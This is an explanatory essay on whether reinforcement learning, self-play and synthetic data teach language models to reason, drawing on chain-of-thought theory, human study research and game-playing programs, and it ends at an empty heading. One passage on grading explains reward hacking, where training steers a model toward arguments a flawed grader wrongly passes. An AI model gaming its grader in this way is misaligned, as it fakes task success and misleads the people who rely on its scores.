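# Can Reinforcement Learning, Self-Play and Synthetic Data Teach Language Models to Reason Before Answering?

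## What it means for a model to reason before answering

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work before it gives an answer. Developers began releasing such models in late 2024. They are trained largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Earlier language models learned mostly by predicting text that people had written. Researchers disagreed before the first reasoning models appeared, and still disagree, about whether practice on problems teaches a model to reason or only brings out what it had already learned from that text.

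### How a model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) explains that this loop continues until the model produces a token that marks the end. The loop cannot delete tokens, so the model can correct a mistake only by adding more text.

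The probabilities come from pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and keep adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the quantity that training drives down is

loss = −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

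Each term penalizes the model for giving the true next token a low probability. The penalty is zero if that probability is 1 and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. The formula doesn't measure truth or usefulness directly, so they affect the penalty only so far as true and useful text is easier to predict.

A base model is one that has been through pretraining but no reinforcement learning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, prints a sample from one, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. The prompt is an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model correctly supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the position of the year 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. It is continuing a document, and many documents contain text like this.

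### Why intermediate steps help

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. To produce a token, the model passes its input through the stack once. The number of layers is fixed, so the model can take only a fixed number of sequential steps to produce each token, whether it is completing a stock phrase or starting the answer to a long multiplication.

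The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Of 2 Minds*, an extract from a 2011 book, asks readers to work out 17 × 24. Suppose a weak model has to answer immediately. The first token it writes after the equals sign is already part of the answer, and it has only one pass through its layers to compute that token. It might produce 398, which is about the right size but wrong, and it writes nothing afterwards that could reveal the mistake.

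Now let the same model write first:

> 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 64. The sum is 404. But 7 × 4 = 28, so the answer must end in 8, and 404 does not. I'll redo 17 × 4. 10 × 4 = 40 and 7 × 4 = 28, so it is 68. 340 + 68 = 408.

The answer is 408. (Both outputs are invented for illustration, and a strong current model would get this product right without any working.) Researchers call such intermediate text a chain of thought. The mistake, 17 × 4 = 64, remains in the text, but later tokens could draw on earlier ones, so the model could compare 404 with a separate calculation and redo the faulty step. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025), a robotics paper, describes written tokens as a way to "lock in" intermediate results for later tokens to use, much as a person doing long addition writes down the carried digits.

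Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can compute only what very shallow parallel circuits can if it answers directly. If it first writes T intermediate tokens, it can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can, provided its internal vectors grow slightly with the length of the input. Writing these tokens in effect raises the limit on serial work from the number of layers to the number of tokens written.

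They also trained small transformers on four kinds of problem, with and without a chain of thought. One was modular addition, whose parts a network can handle in parallel, and a single layer was enough for the simplest version. The other three included iterated squaring, where each squaring depends on the result of the one before. On these three, models without a chain of thought needed a great many layers or failed, while models that used it succeeded with only a few layers.

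What a model can compute also depends on how much it writes before answering. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that intermediate steps add very little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model gains a clear new ability, roughly that of tracking a changing state through a long series of moves. All these theorems concern what some setting of the weights could compute. They don't establish whether any training method will find that setting, which is what reinforcement learning has to do.

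Some of the benefit may also have little to do with the content of the steps. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), transformers did better on certain parallelizable problems when they could produce a row of meaningless dots before the answer, because each extra token brings extra computation. The effect in large models looks modest so far. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler text raised the score of Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition mathematics. Other researchers are working on "latent thought", which adds computing steps without putting them into words (*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, 2025).

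In 2026, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning (*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The newest, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. That figure is rough because a model estimated the human times for some benchmarks. The task length at which frontier models succeed half the time without written reasoning has doubled about once a year since 2019. An earlier study of software tasks, which allowed written reasoning, found a doubling time of about six months, and the two trends diverge after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since then to reasoning that models write out.

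### Fast and slow thinking

AI researchers have borrowed the terms System 1 and System 2 from psychology. In Kahneman's account, System 1 works automatically and quickly, with little effort, as when someone reads a billboard or answers 2 + 2. System 2 covers mental work that takes attention and effort, such as calculating 17 × 24 or checking a complicated argument. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classes a model's direct answer as System 1 thinking and step-by-step methods as System 2.

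People who use the analogy mostly mean speed, effort and two habits of careful thinkers: checking results and changing approach when a method is going badly. The worked example includes a check. Giving up on splitting 24 and computing 17 × 25 − 17 instead would be a change of approach. Speed and effort are easy to measure by counting tokens. Checking and changing approach are harder to measure, but they matter more here because a model can write at length without doing either.

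*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) calls the likeness "functional rather than mechanistic", meaning that it is a likeness in behaviour. The paper adds that people shift between the two modes as a situation demands, whereas how much a model reasons depends partly on a setting, from none to high, that a developer chooses.

Psychologists disagree about whether the division is sound. Kahneman calls the two systems "fictitious characters" and says neither corresponds to a particular part of the brain. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend a distinction between two types of process but have dropped the labels System 1 and System 2, which Stanovich had introduced. They define the reflective type by its reliance on working memory and its support for hypothetical thinking, and treat many of the familiar contrasts,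 including fast versus slow, as correlates only. Keren and Schul, whose criticism *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) summarises, go further and argue that speed, effort and consciousness do not always vary together in experiments, so a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic.

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, challenges another assumption, that people can reach some answers only through deliberation, not intuition. In one standard test, people win a prize for drawing a red marble and can draw from a tray with 1 red marble in 10 or a tray with 9 in 100. Many choose the larger tray because it holds more red marbles, though the odds are worse. The usual explanation is that people need System 2 to see the right answer. De Neys reviewed the evidence on logical, moral and cooperative choices and found no solid basis for tying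 particular answers to deliberation. He also criticizes the leading accounts of how people switch between the two modes, which makes the contrast between people and models less clear than it first appears.

His objection applies fairly well to language models. Whether a problem requires a chain of thought depends on the model, since a later model may directly answer a question that an earlier one could answer only by writing out the steps. It is therefore safest to use "System 2" as shorthand for what a model observably does on a given problem, without claiming that the model contains a separate faculty.

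### Practice and imitation

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, including a great deal of written reasoning, and asking the model to think step by step often improves its answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) adds feedback on whether the model's own attempts succeed, which imitation doesn't provide. Lambert introduces RL with a thermostat that begins by switching the heater on and off at random. It receives a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and over many trials it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold.

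In this loop, a language model writes several attempts at each of a large number of problems. A verifier, which is any procedure that decides whether an attempt is correct, scores them. Training then adjusts the weights to make the correct attempts more probable, and the cycle repeats, often with the same problems. In one of Lambert's examples, the problem is to sum all primes below 20, and the verifier is a short program that extracts the final answer from the text and compares it with 77. In another, the problem is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the verifier runs the function on a few inputs and checks the outputs. An explanation of opportunity cost can't be checked this way, so someone or something has to judge it.

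Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write imitation and practice as versions of one formula. For every token, training computes the change to the weights that would make that token more probable, then multiplies the change by a number. In pretraining the number is 1 for every token, whether it comes from a proof or an advertisement. In the simplest kind of practice it is 1 for each token of a correct attempt and 0 for each token of a wrong one. More elaborate algorithms, such as GRPO, also make failed attempts less probable. During practice the model also trains on text it wrote itself, so the feedback concerns mistakes that this particular model makes.

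Say a model tries 17 × 24 eight times and reaches 408 twice. Training makes whatever the model did in those two attempts more likely, and after many rounds it may succeed six times in eight. That would raise its pass@1, the share of problems it solves in a single attempt, from 25% to 75% on this problem. (Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.) If all eight attempts had failed, or all eight had succeeded, training would have had no better attempts to favor. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. RL's dependence on occasional success is the source of the suspicion that it only makes existing solutions more likely, an effect that researchers call sharpening.

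In these examples the score is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. If the chain of thought quoted earlier is one of the two successes, training reinforces every token in it equally, including both the slip and the check that exposed it. A process reward scores the individual steps and could give the slip a lower score, but it needs a grader that can judge them.

Attempts written by a model are one kind of synthetic data, which is training material that comes from a model rather than people. In distillation, one model trains on solutions written by another, usually stronger, model. This is imitation again, though the other model may have learned to write those solutions through practice. In self-play, a model improves by playing against itself or a copy, as a chess program can, or by working on problems it sets itself. In the second case, the model acts as both the proposer,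 which writes a problem, and the solver, which tries to solve it.

### Deliberate answering and deliberate learning

RL may produce a model that checks its work, but the learning itself need not involve any thought. A verifier scores each attempt, and an update rule changes the weights. In the simplest version, the model does not choose the problem or work out why an attempt failed. Pretraining is even more mechanical. The network processes a page of a textbook, each token contributes a small adjustment to the weights, and training moves on to the next page. A student puzzled by a line on that page can stop, try an example, find the misunderstanding and reread the line, and will probably remember the page differently as a result.

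We therefore need evidence on two separate questions. The first is whether a model can learn to deliberate when it answers, spending effort where it is needed, catching its own errors and dropping an approach that is failing. The second is whether it can deliberate while it learns, so that its thinking about a text, or its choice of what to practise, changes what it retains.

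## The argument from human study and the obstacles predicted for it

In 2023 and 2024, developers had a practical reason to look beyond pretraining because they were running short of text. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. According to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a public copy of much of the internet contains about 30 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, and repeating the same text stops helping after roughly 16 passes. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the essay in June 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models. He argued that models could learn much more from limited text if they studied it as people do.

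Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, had covered some of the same ground six months earlier. Patel, a podcaster, wrote the essay as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. In his own voice he put the odds at 70% that larger models, better algorithms and better hardware would lead by 2040 to AI that can do most mental work, and at 30% that the Skeptic was right. Together, the two essays supply this argument:

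1. Pretraining is like skimming, and the supply of good text to skim is running out.
2. People learn difficult material by reading slowly, thinking it over and practising until they succeed.
3. The internet contains few records of long reasoning, so imitation alone won't teach a model to reason at length.
4. A good base model already solves hard problems occasionally, and a grader can pick out those attempts.
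5. Rewarding them raises the success rate, which brings harder problems within reach.
6. Where there is no answer key, a model can act as the grader, because judging reasoning is easier than producing it.
7. Practice can therefore teach a model to plan, search for solutions and correct its own errors.

### The textbook comparison

Aschenbrenner contrasts how language models train with how a person learns from "a really dense math textbook". The person reads a couple of pages slowly, thinks about them, discusses them with friends and then tries some practice problems. When they fail, they try another way, get feedback and keep going until the material "clicks". A language model in training has the words "just flying by". Aschenbrenner says people would also learn little at that speed, and that rereading the book repeatedly might only lead them to memorize it.

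The comparison combines several activities that call for different training methods. Solving practice problems closely resembles RL with an answer key. Thinking about a page is more like having a model write notes on it and then training the model on those notes, a form of synthetic data. Aschenbrenner treats these methods as attempts at the same thing, but one could work without the other. RL might make a model excellent at solving problems even if nobody finds a way for it to learn more from a page by thinking about it.

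Aschenbrenner is more precise in a footnote about a "missing middle" in how models learn. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could translate from English into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person learning from the same materials, when its prompt included a dictionary and grammar materials. The model's weights did not change, so it could not do this without those materials in the prompt. Pretraining on the same materials would change the weights but, he says, teach the model much less. People turn what they have just understood into lasting skill by practising, and he wanted an equivalent for models, in which a model thinks about new material, practises using it, and has the results trained into its weights.

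### Thinking for longer

Aschenbrenner also wanted models to think for longer when they answer. He estimated that in mid-2024 they could reason for only hundreds of tokens before they got stuck or went astray. He blamed the training data, since hardly anyone publishes a complete internal monologue from a month of work on a project. Published proofs, for example, usually leave out the approaches that failed, so they give a model few examples of someone abandoning a bad idea to imitate. He concluded that models needed a new kind of training to learn what he called a "System II outer loop", the habit of checking, planning and changing approach over a long task. He thought a small amount of RL might be enough, because the models already had most of the underlying ability.

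He illustrated the possible gain by converting tokens into human working time:

| Tokens of reasoning | Time a person would need | Increase over ChatGPT in mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 10 times |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 100 times |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 1,000 times |
| Millions | Multiple months | 10,000 times |

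The table assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, so a workweek is 240,000 tokens and a million tokens is a little over four weeks. These figures describe only the amount of thinking. A model could fill a million tokens with repetition, and a person who spends months on a project also runs experiments and talks to colleagues. Aschenbrenner estimated the benefit of extra thinking using a ratio from research on the board game Hex, which suggested that 10,000 times more thinking might equal about 1,000 times more pretraining. He presented this as a possibility and had no evidence that the ratio would hold for language.

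### Learning from rare successes

Patel's Believer argues that RL becomes practical once a model sometimes gets the right answer. If a model writes a correct 500-line program once in 100 attempts, training can reward that attempt. The success rate rises to 10 in 100 and then 90 in 100, and the model moves on to 1,000-line programs.

How often would training find anything to reward? If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the model makes k independent attempts at a problem, then

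P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% success rate and makes 16 attempts at each problem, the chance of at least one success on a problem is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The other 85% of problems produce only failures. At a 10% success rate, about 81% of problems produce at least one success, so practice becomes far more productive after the first improvement. At 90%, all 16 attempts succeed on about 19% of problems. Those problems offer no better attempts to favor, and harder problems become useful.

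A much lower starting rate would stall the process. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, only about 0.16% of problems would produce a success in 16 attempts, and an even chance of success on any one problem would take roughly 6,900 attempts.

Even the 15% is a best case, which requires the model to have the same 1% chance on every problem. If it instead always solved one problem in 100 and never solved the rest, its average would still be 1%, but no problem would produce both successes and failures. Patel's argument depends on the model succeeding occasionally on many different problems, which an average score can't establish.

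If a single mistake would ruin a 20-step proof, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the proof in about 1.2% of attempts. Raising its accuracy on each step to 89% increases that to about 10%, and 99.5% accuracy increases it to about 90%. The model could therefore go from Patel's 1 in 100 to 90 in 100 without learning any new kind of step, just by becoming more reliable at steps it usually gets right already. But for a 100-step proof, 80% accuracy gives about two successes in ten billion attempts. Practice would have to begin with shorter proofs, or the model would have to learn to catch its mistakes along the way.

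### Whether judging is easier than producing

For problems without an answer key, the Believer relies on a different claim, that models "just have to be better at evaluating reasoning than at doing it". Patel offers little evidence for it beyond Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model critiques its own output against written principles, and his impression that GPT-4 was better at explaining why an answer was wrong than at finding the right one. A footnote adds that weak graders might even be preferable, by analogy with a pair of networks in which one produces imitations and the other tries to detect them. If the detector is far too strong, it stops giving useful feedback. The comparison is loose, because an expert grader can still tell a weak model which of its attempts succeeded.

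The claim is true of some problems. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a fair amount of trial and error, while checking 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. A long argument about the causes of a war is harder to check, because a judge needs to know enough to notice what it leaves out.

Research on people provides some support. *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (Lombrozo, 2024) reviews an experiment in which participants judged arguments about reasoning problems without knowing that they had made some of them earlier in the study. They rejected their own invalid arguments about two-thirds of the time, and rejected their valid ones less often. People can thus catch their own errors, at least when they don't recognize the argument as theirs.

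Suppose a model is right in 10 of 100 attempts, and a grader of that quality passes all 10 but rejects only two-thirds of the 90 wrong ones. It passes 40 attempts, of which 10 are right. That raises the share of right attempts from 10% to 25%, so even a mediocre grader can help training. But if the model is right only once in 100 attempts, the grader passes that one and 33 wrong ones, and about 97% of the rewards go to mistakes.

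This assumes that the grader's errors are random. If the grader always passes a certain kind of bad argument, training will make that argument more common, since it gets the same reward as a correct one. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a flaw in the grader instead of by doing the task. A grader's average accuracy is therefore only a partial guide to how well it will work in training, because training can steer a model toward the mistakes the grader misses.

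### The Skeptic's case

The Skeptic in *Will scaling work?* first objects that reasoning is hard to grade. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could learn by playing itself because every game ends in a win or a loss, but the Skeptic says that "novel reasoning doesn't have a concrete win condition". The Skeptic adds that language models had so far been unable to correct their own reasoning.

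The remark about self-correction was too strong. In an example that Lombrozo gives, GPT-4 denied that 420 is 60% of 700, calculated 0.60 × 700 = 420, and then withdrew its first answer. But that is simple arithmetic, and it doesn't answer the larger objection. That objection is weak for mathematics and programming, which have answer keys and tests, but much stronger for history, law or the choice of a research question. The most important question is whether habits that a model learns on checkable problems, such as looking for its own errors, carry over to questions that nobody can check mechanically.

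The next predicted obstacle is the amount of computing required. Many systems for mathematics and code at the time used tree search, in which a model proposes several possible next steps, then several continuations of each. With five options at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion complete paths. AlphaGo needed an enormous amount of computing for a single game, and the Skeptic asks how much more it would take to search "the space of all possible human thought". Larger models would add to the computing needed. The Skeptic estimates that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need a billion times more computing than the largest models of 2023, though he admits that the scaling curves behind this estimate are "handwavy".

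The Believer's method samples only paths to which the model assigns a high probability, instead of searching every path, so sixteen complete attempts at a 20-step problem take 320 steps. The number of attempts needed then depends mainly on how good the model is to begin with. One success takes 100 attempts on average if the model succeeds 1% of the time, and 10,000 if it succeeds 0.01% of the time. The Skeptic's estimate therefore applies best to problems that the starting model almost never solves.

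The Skeptic's last main objection is that RL is good at "bringing out latent capabilities" but nobody had shown that it increases a model's underlying abilities. Aschenbrenner accepts much of this, since he also thinks the ability is mostly there already, but he expects bringing it out to be very valuable.

They may also mean different things by "a new ability". Lombrozo describes a similar puzzle about people, who can learn by thinking even though thinking gives them no new information. Someone might know that today is Wednesday, and that a certain parking lot is off limits on Wednesdays, without realizing that they can't park there today. Combining the two facts gives them a conclusion they can act on. Lombrozo counts this as learning, and by that standard a model that learns to combine what it knows has learned something too.

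The Skeptic could reply that pretraining still sets the limit, but whether it does depends on what has to be latent in the base model. A base model might be able to produce every step of a 100-step proof and still have practically no chance of writing the whole proof. If RL gets it to do so, the steps were latent, but the finished proof was latent only in the sense that its probability was above zero. Both sides could then claim to be right unless they had agreed on a test beforehand.

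In an appendix, the Skeptic raises a further problem about how models learn rather than how they answer. A child who hears that the sun is at the center of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, but a model that had never trained on astronomy would not change this way after training on a single copy of Copernicus, because each example moves the weights only slightly. More practice problems would not obviously fix this.

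These are the results that would count for or against each claim:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding rare successes makes them common | The success rate on new problems climbs during RL | Gains appear only on the practised problems, or stop early |
| Long reasoning needs a new kind of training | RL produces useful checking and replanning that the base model rarely shows | The base model does the same when a prompt asks for it |
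| Judging is easier than producing | A model can tell right from wrong answers on problems it usually fails | Its judgments are no better than chance on those problems |
| Novel reasoning can't be graded | Gains stay within subjects that have answer keys | Experts who don't know which model wrote what also see gains in other subjects |
| The computing cost is prohibitive | Each further gain costs more than developers can afford | Large gains come from a modest addition to the cost of pretraining |
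| RL only brings out latent ability | With enough attempts, the base model solves everything the trained model can | The trained model reliably solves problems that the base model fails in a very large number of attempts |
| Thinking about a text improves learning from it | A model that also trains on its own notes later does better without the text than one given the same computing for rereading | The two models do equally well |

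### What research on students supports

The textbook comparison depends on the assumption that explaining and practising help people more than rereading. Psychologists have tested this many times. They usually report the results as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores. An effect of 0.5 would move an average student from the middle of the comparison group to about the 69th percentile.

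In research on self-explanation, learners explain material to themselves as they study. In an early experiment described in *Relational Reasoning and Educational Applications*, 24 eighth-graders answered questions about the circulatory system, and 14 of them then read a passage of 101 sentences, explaining each sentence as they went. Lombrozo reports that explaining improved learning in this and similar studies, most of all on questions that went beyond the material. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers of a 2018 meta-analysis, gives an effect of 0.79 for students reading a text, the activity that most resembles pretraining, compared with 0.48 for students solving problems and 0.36 for students studying worked examples.

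The evidence for mathematics is weaker. Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found small to moderate gains on tests given straight after the lesson, but much less evidence that the gains last or that self-explanation works reliably in classrooms. This gap matters because Aschenbrenner's reader is studying mathematics and wants to remember it.

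Retrieval practice, which means answering questions from memory, has firmer support. In the basic experiment, described in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, everyone studies the material once. Some people then study it again, while others spend the same amount of time taking a test on it, so extra time can't explain a difference in the results. *Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?* cites an average effect of 0.50 over restudying across 61 studies, and an effect of 0.40 when people have to apply what they learned in a new way. The benefits are similar in classroom studies, with averages between 0.54 and 0.67 in the three meta-analyses listed in *Examining the Testing Effect in University Teaching*.

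Mistakes may be part of the reason. In *Learning from mistakes* (2026), the size of people's errors helped predict how much they benefited from a test. The benefit was modest in absolute terms, with an average error on the final test of 49.7 after testing and 52.3 after restudying, although the effect size was 0.57.

Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, studied how much practice students need, using more than a million student responses in 27 datasets from educational software. After lectures and readings, students got about 65% of questions right at the first attempt. A typical student needed about seven practice attempts to reach 80%. Reading therefore clearly helped, although some of that 65% may reflect what students already knew. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* notes that the software also gave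 immediate feedback, which makes practice more effective.

Koedinger and his colleagues also concluded that students learn at remarkably similar rates, but that finding is less secure. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) fitted the same model to 26 of the datasets but changed which practice attempts they included. The estimated differences between students' learning rates more than doubled in the median dataset under one choice and were several times larger under another. The estimates of how much students knew at the start hardly changed.

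Psychologists have argued longest about deliberate practice, structured work aimed at improving a particular skill. K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues proposed in 1993 that differences in practice largely explain why some experts outperform others. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* reports that their study of violinists implied a correlation of 0.70 between practice and performance, whereas the average across studies of music is 0.48. *Facing facts about deliberate practice* (Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues, 2014) estimated that practice accounts for about a third of the reliable differences in performance in music and in chess. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, a later review of five meta-analyses, concluded that practice is important but usually leaves more than half of the differences unexplained.

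Much of the dispute is about definitions. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* objects that an influential analysis of 88 studies counted activities that don't meet Ericsson's original definition. When Ericsson and a co-author kept only the studies that met stricter criteria, practice accounted for more than half of the differences after correction for measurement error, according to *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*.

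This dispute has limited bearing on the argument about models, because it concerns why some people end up better than others, while the argument depends only on the claim that practice improves a given learner. If every violinist practised for the same number of hours, the amount of practice would explain none of the differences between them, even if all of them had improved enormously.

### Where the comparison breaks down

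The research supports Aschenbrenner's claim that people generally learn more by explaining and testing themselves than by rereading a text. Something similar may also help machines. Lombrozo describes an experiment with programs trained by RL on tasks about relations and causes. Programs that learned to predict explanations along with the solutions did better than programs that received the explanations as input. The researchers supplied the explanations, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a machine can improve by writing its own.

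A bigger difficulty is that students in these experiments can already reason. Explaining a passage helps them learn about the circulatory system, but nobody expects it to teach them how to think. For Aschenbrenner and Patel's argument to hold, practice must teach models to reason, or at least make them use an ability they seldom show. Research on study methods is much more relevant to whether thinking can improve what a model retains from a text than to whether practice can teach it to reason.

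A student can also learn from a failed attempt by working out what went wrong, whereas a model whose attempts all fail usually learns nothing from them. The model can partly make up for this by trying a problem thousands of times, while the students in Koedinger's data needed about seven attempts to improve noticeably. Models therefore resemble human students more in how they practise, by trying, failing and trying again, than in how they improve.

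Models also don't have the same reasons as people to think things through. Lombrozo argues that people wait to reason until they need an answer because they have limited memory and time, and can't work out every consequence of a fact when they first learn it. She expects people and machines to diverge as machines escape those limits. A system with very reliable memory might recall an answer that a person would have to work out.

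## Earlier evidence from board games and small language-model experiments

Aschenbrenner and Patel could draw on experiments with computer programs as well as the example of human students. By 2017, programs had gone from weak to expert play in board games by practising, and from 2022 researchers tried similar training loops on language models. Much larger training runs have since overtaken these experiments, but the experiments were simple enough for researchers to work out which parts produced the improvement.

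### Expert iteration in Hex

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) tested a method they named expert iteration on the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain. The experiments used a 9×9 board. The idea behind the method came from dual-process psychology. A good player's intuition picks out the lines worth analysing, and repeated analysis improves that intuition. In their program, a neural network that chose moves immediately stood in for intuition (System 1), and a tree search stood in for analysis (System 2).

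The search estimates how good a move is by simulating games from the current position, 10,000 of them for each move. It spends more simulations on moves that have led to wins so far, and finally plays the move it has tried most often. One round of expert iteration then goes like this:

1. The network plays games against itself, which supplies a varied set of positions.
2. The search analyses each position slowly and works out which moves it prefers.
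3. A new network learns to predict those preferences from the position alone.
4. The search uses the new network to decide which moves to examine first, which makes the search stronger, and the next round begins.

Step 3 is imitation, as in pretraining, except that the network imitates a stronger player that the program itself has built. In a preliminary test, Anthony and colleagues trained a network on about 400,000 moves from the plain search. The network won 87 of 162 games against that search without looking ahead.

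In step 4, the network adds a bonus to the score that the search gives each move:

bonus = 100 × (network's probability for the move) / (simulations that have tried the move + 1)

A move to which the network assigns a probability of 0.3 starts with a bonus of 30, which outweighs any record of wins. After 99 simulations the bonus has shrunk to 0.3, and the results of the simulated games matter more. The network's probabilities therefore guide the search early on, but the game results can later outweigh them.

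With this guidance, the search won 97% of its games against plain search. Consulting the network made the search about half as fast, but the extra computing time explains very little of the gain, because doubling the number of simulations in plain search produced a win rate of only 56%.

After running the full loop, Anthony and colleagues matched their program against MoHex 1.0. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad tournament in Hex since 2009, using hand-written methods to prove that certain moves were not worth considering. The new program started with only the rules. It won 75.3% of games when both programs ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many. MoHex 2.0 was already available by then and considerably stronger on larger boards, but the researchers had no access to it.

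They also found that later networks, playing without any search, comfortably beat earlier networks that used search, a result that matters more for the argument about language models. A single pass through the network now produced moves that had once taken thousands of simulations to find. Aschenbrenner wanted something very similar when he asked for a way to turn a model's thinking into lasting skill.

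### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned in two main stages. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network on 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict 57% of the players' moves in positions it had not seen. They then had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, rewarding each of its moves with +1 if it won the game and −1 if it lost.

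The network won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only imitated people. Without any search, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, whereas the best previous network trained only by imitation had won 11%. The complete program added a tree search and a network that estimated who was winning. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) reports that experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away.

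The imitation network nevertheless worked better inside the search than the stronger RL network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while RL had concentrated the network on the single best one. Researchers later compared pass@1 with pass@k in language models to look for the same trade-off, in which a better first choice comes with a narrower set of alternatives.

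AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe how the network started from random play and improved through the same kind of loop as expert iteration, which DeepMind had developed independently. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it was stronger than every earlier version. Anthony and colleagues estimate that training it took about 100,000 times as much computation as training their Hex program. Later that year, DeepMind applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess and shogi without giving it extra knowledge of either game (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

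AlphaGo Zero's network started with no ability at Go, so RL can do more than bring out latent abilities. The Skeptic's claim might still hold for language models if they lack something that made this progress possible, most obviously search. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules, so it could look ahead from any position and often find a better move than its network's first choice. A language model that samples a few solutions to a problem has no equally dependable way to improve on its own answers.

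### Trading training for search

AlphaZero's strength depends on how much compute is used to train it and how much it searches during a game. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far one can replace the other by training about 200 Hex models of various sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and varying how much they searched during play. On the 9×9 board, ten times more training compute allowed about fifteen times less search for the same playing strength. Jones was surprised that one could so easily replace the other, and suggests that search uses compute efficiently because it only has to improve play in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

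Aschenbrenner's estimate that 10,000 times more thinking might be worth 1,000 times more pretraining depends on this kind of exchange rate. Jones's figures would make it worth about 2,500 times more training. But Jones's searches ranged from one position to 512, so a 10,000-fold increase is about 20 times the largest increase tested. The benefit of more search also levelled off for any given network. The result is good evidence that thinking time can substitute for training in Hex, but poor evidence for a particular exchange rate in language. A chapter of the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) discusses the same trade-off for AI models generally, including how to divide a fixed budget between a stronger base model and more computing per query.

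### What games supply

Three features of these games made practice unusually effective:

| Feature | In Hex or Go | In language |
|---|---|---|
| A certain winner | The rules settle every game | An answer key or tests for some problems, and nothing comparable for an essay |
| A small set of moves | At most 81 in 9×9 Hex, and about 250 in a typical Go position | Tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step |
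| An opponent of matched strength | A copy of the program | Usually a fixed list of problems that doesn't get harder |

A program that plays itself faces an opponent of equal strength, so it wins about half its games and gets a steady mixture of successes and failures however good it becomes. But a model working through a fixed list of problems eventually runs out of ones it solves only some of the time.

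The early language-model experiments worked around these gaps. Researchers used an answer key or a set of tests in place of a game's win or loss, sampled whole solutions instead of searching token by token, and mostly kept to a fixed list of problems. DeepMind's later AlphaProof wrote mathematical proofs that a program could check, so its results could again be judged with certainty, as in a board game.

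### Keeping the solutions that work

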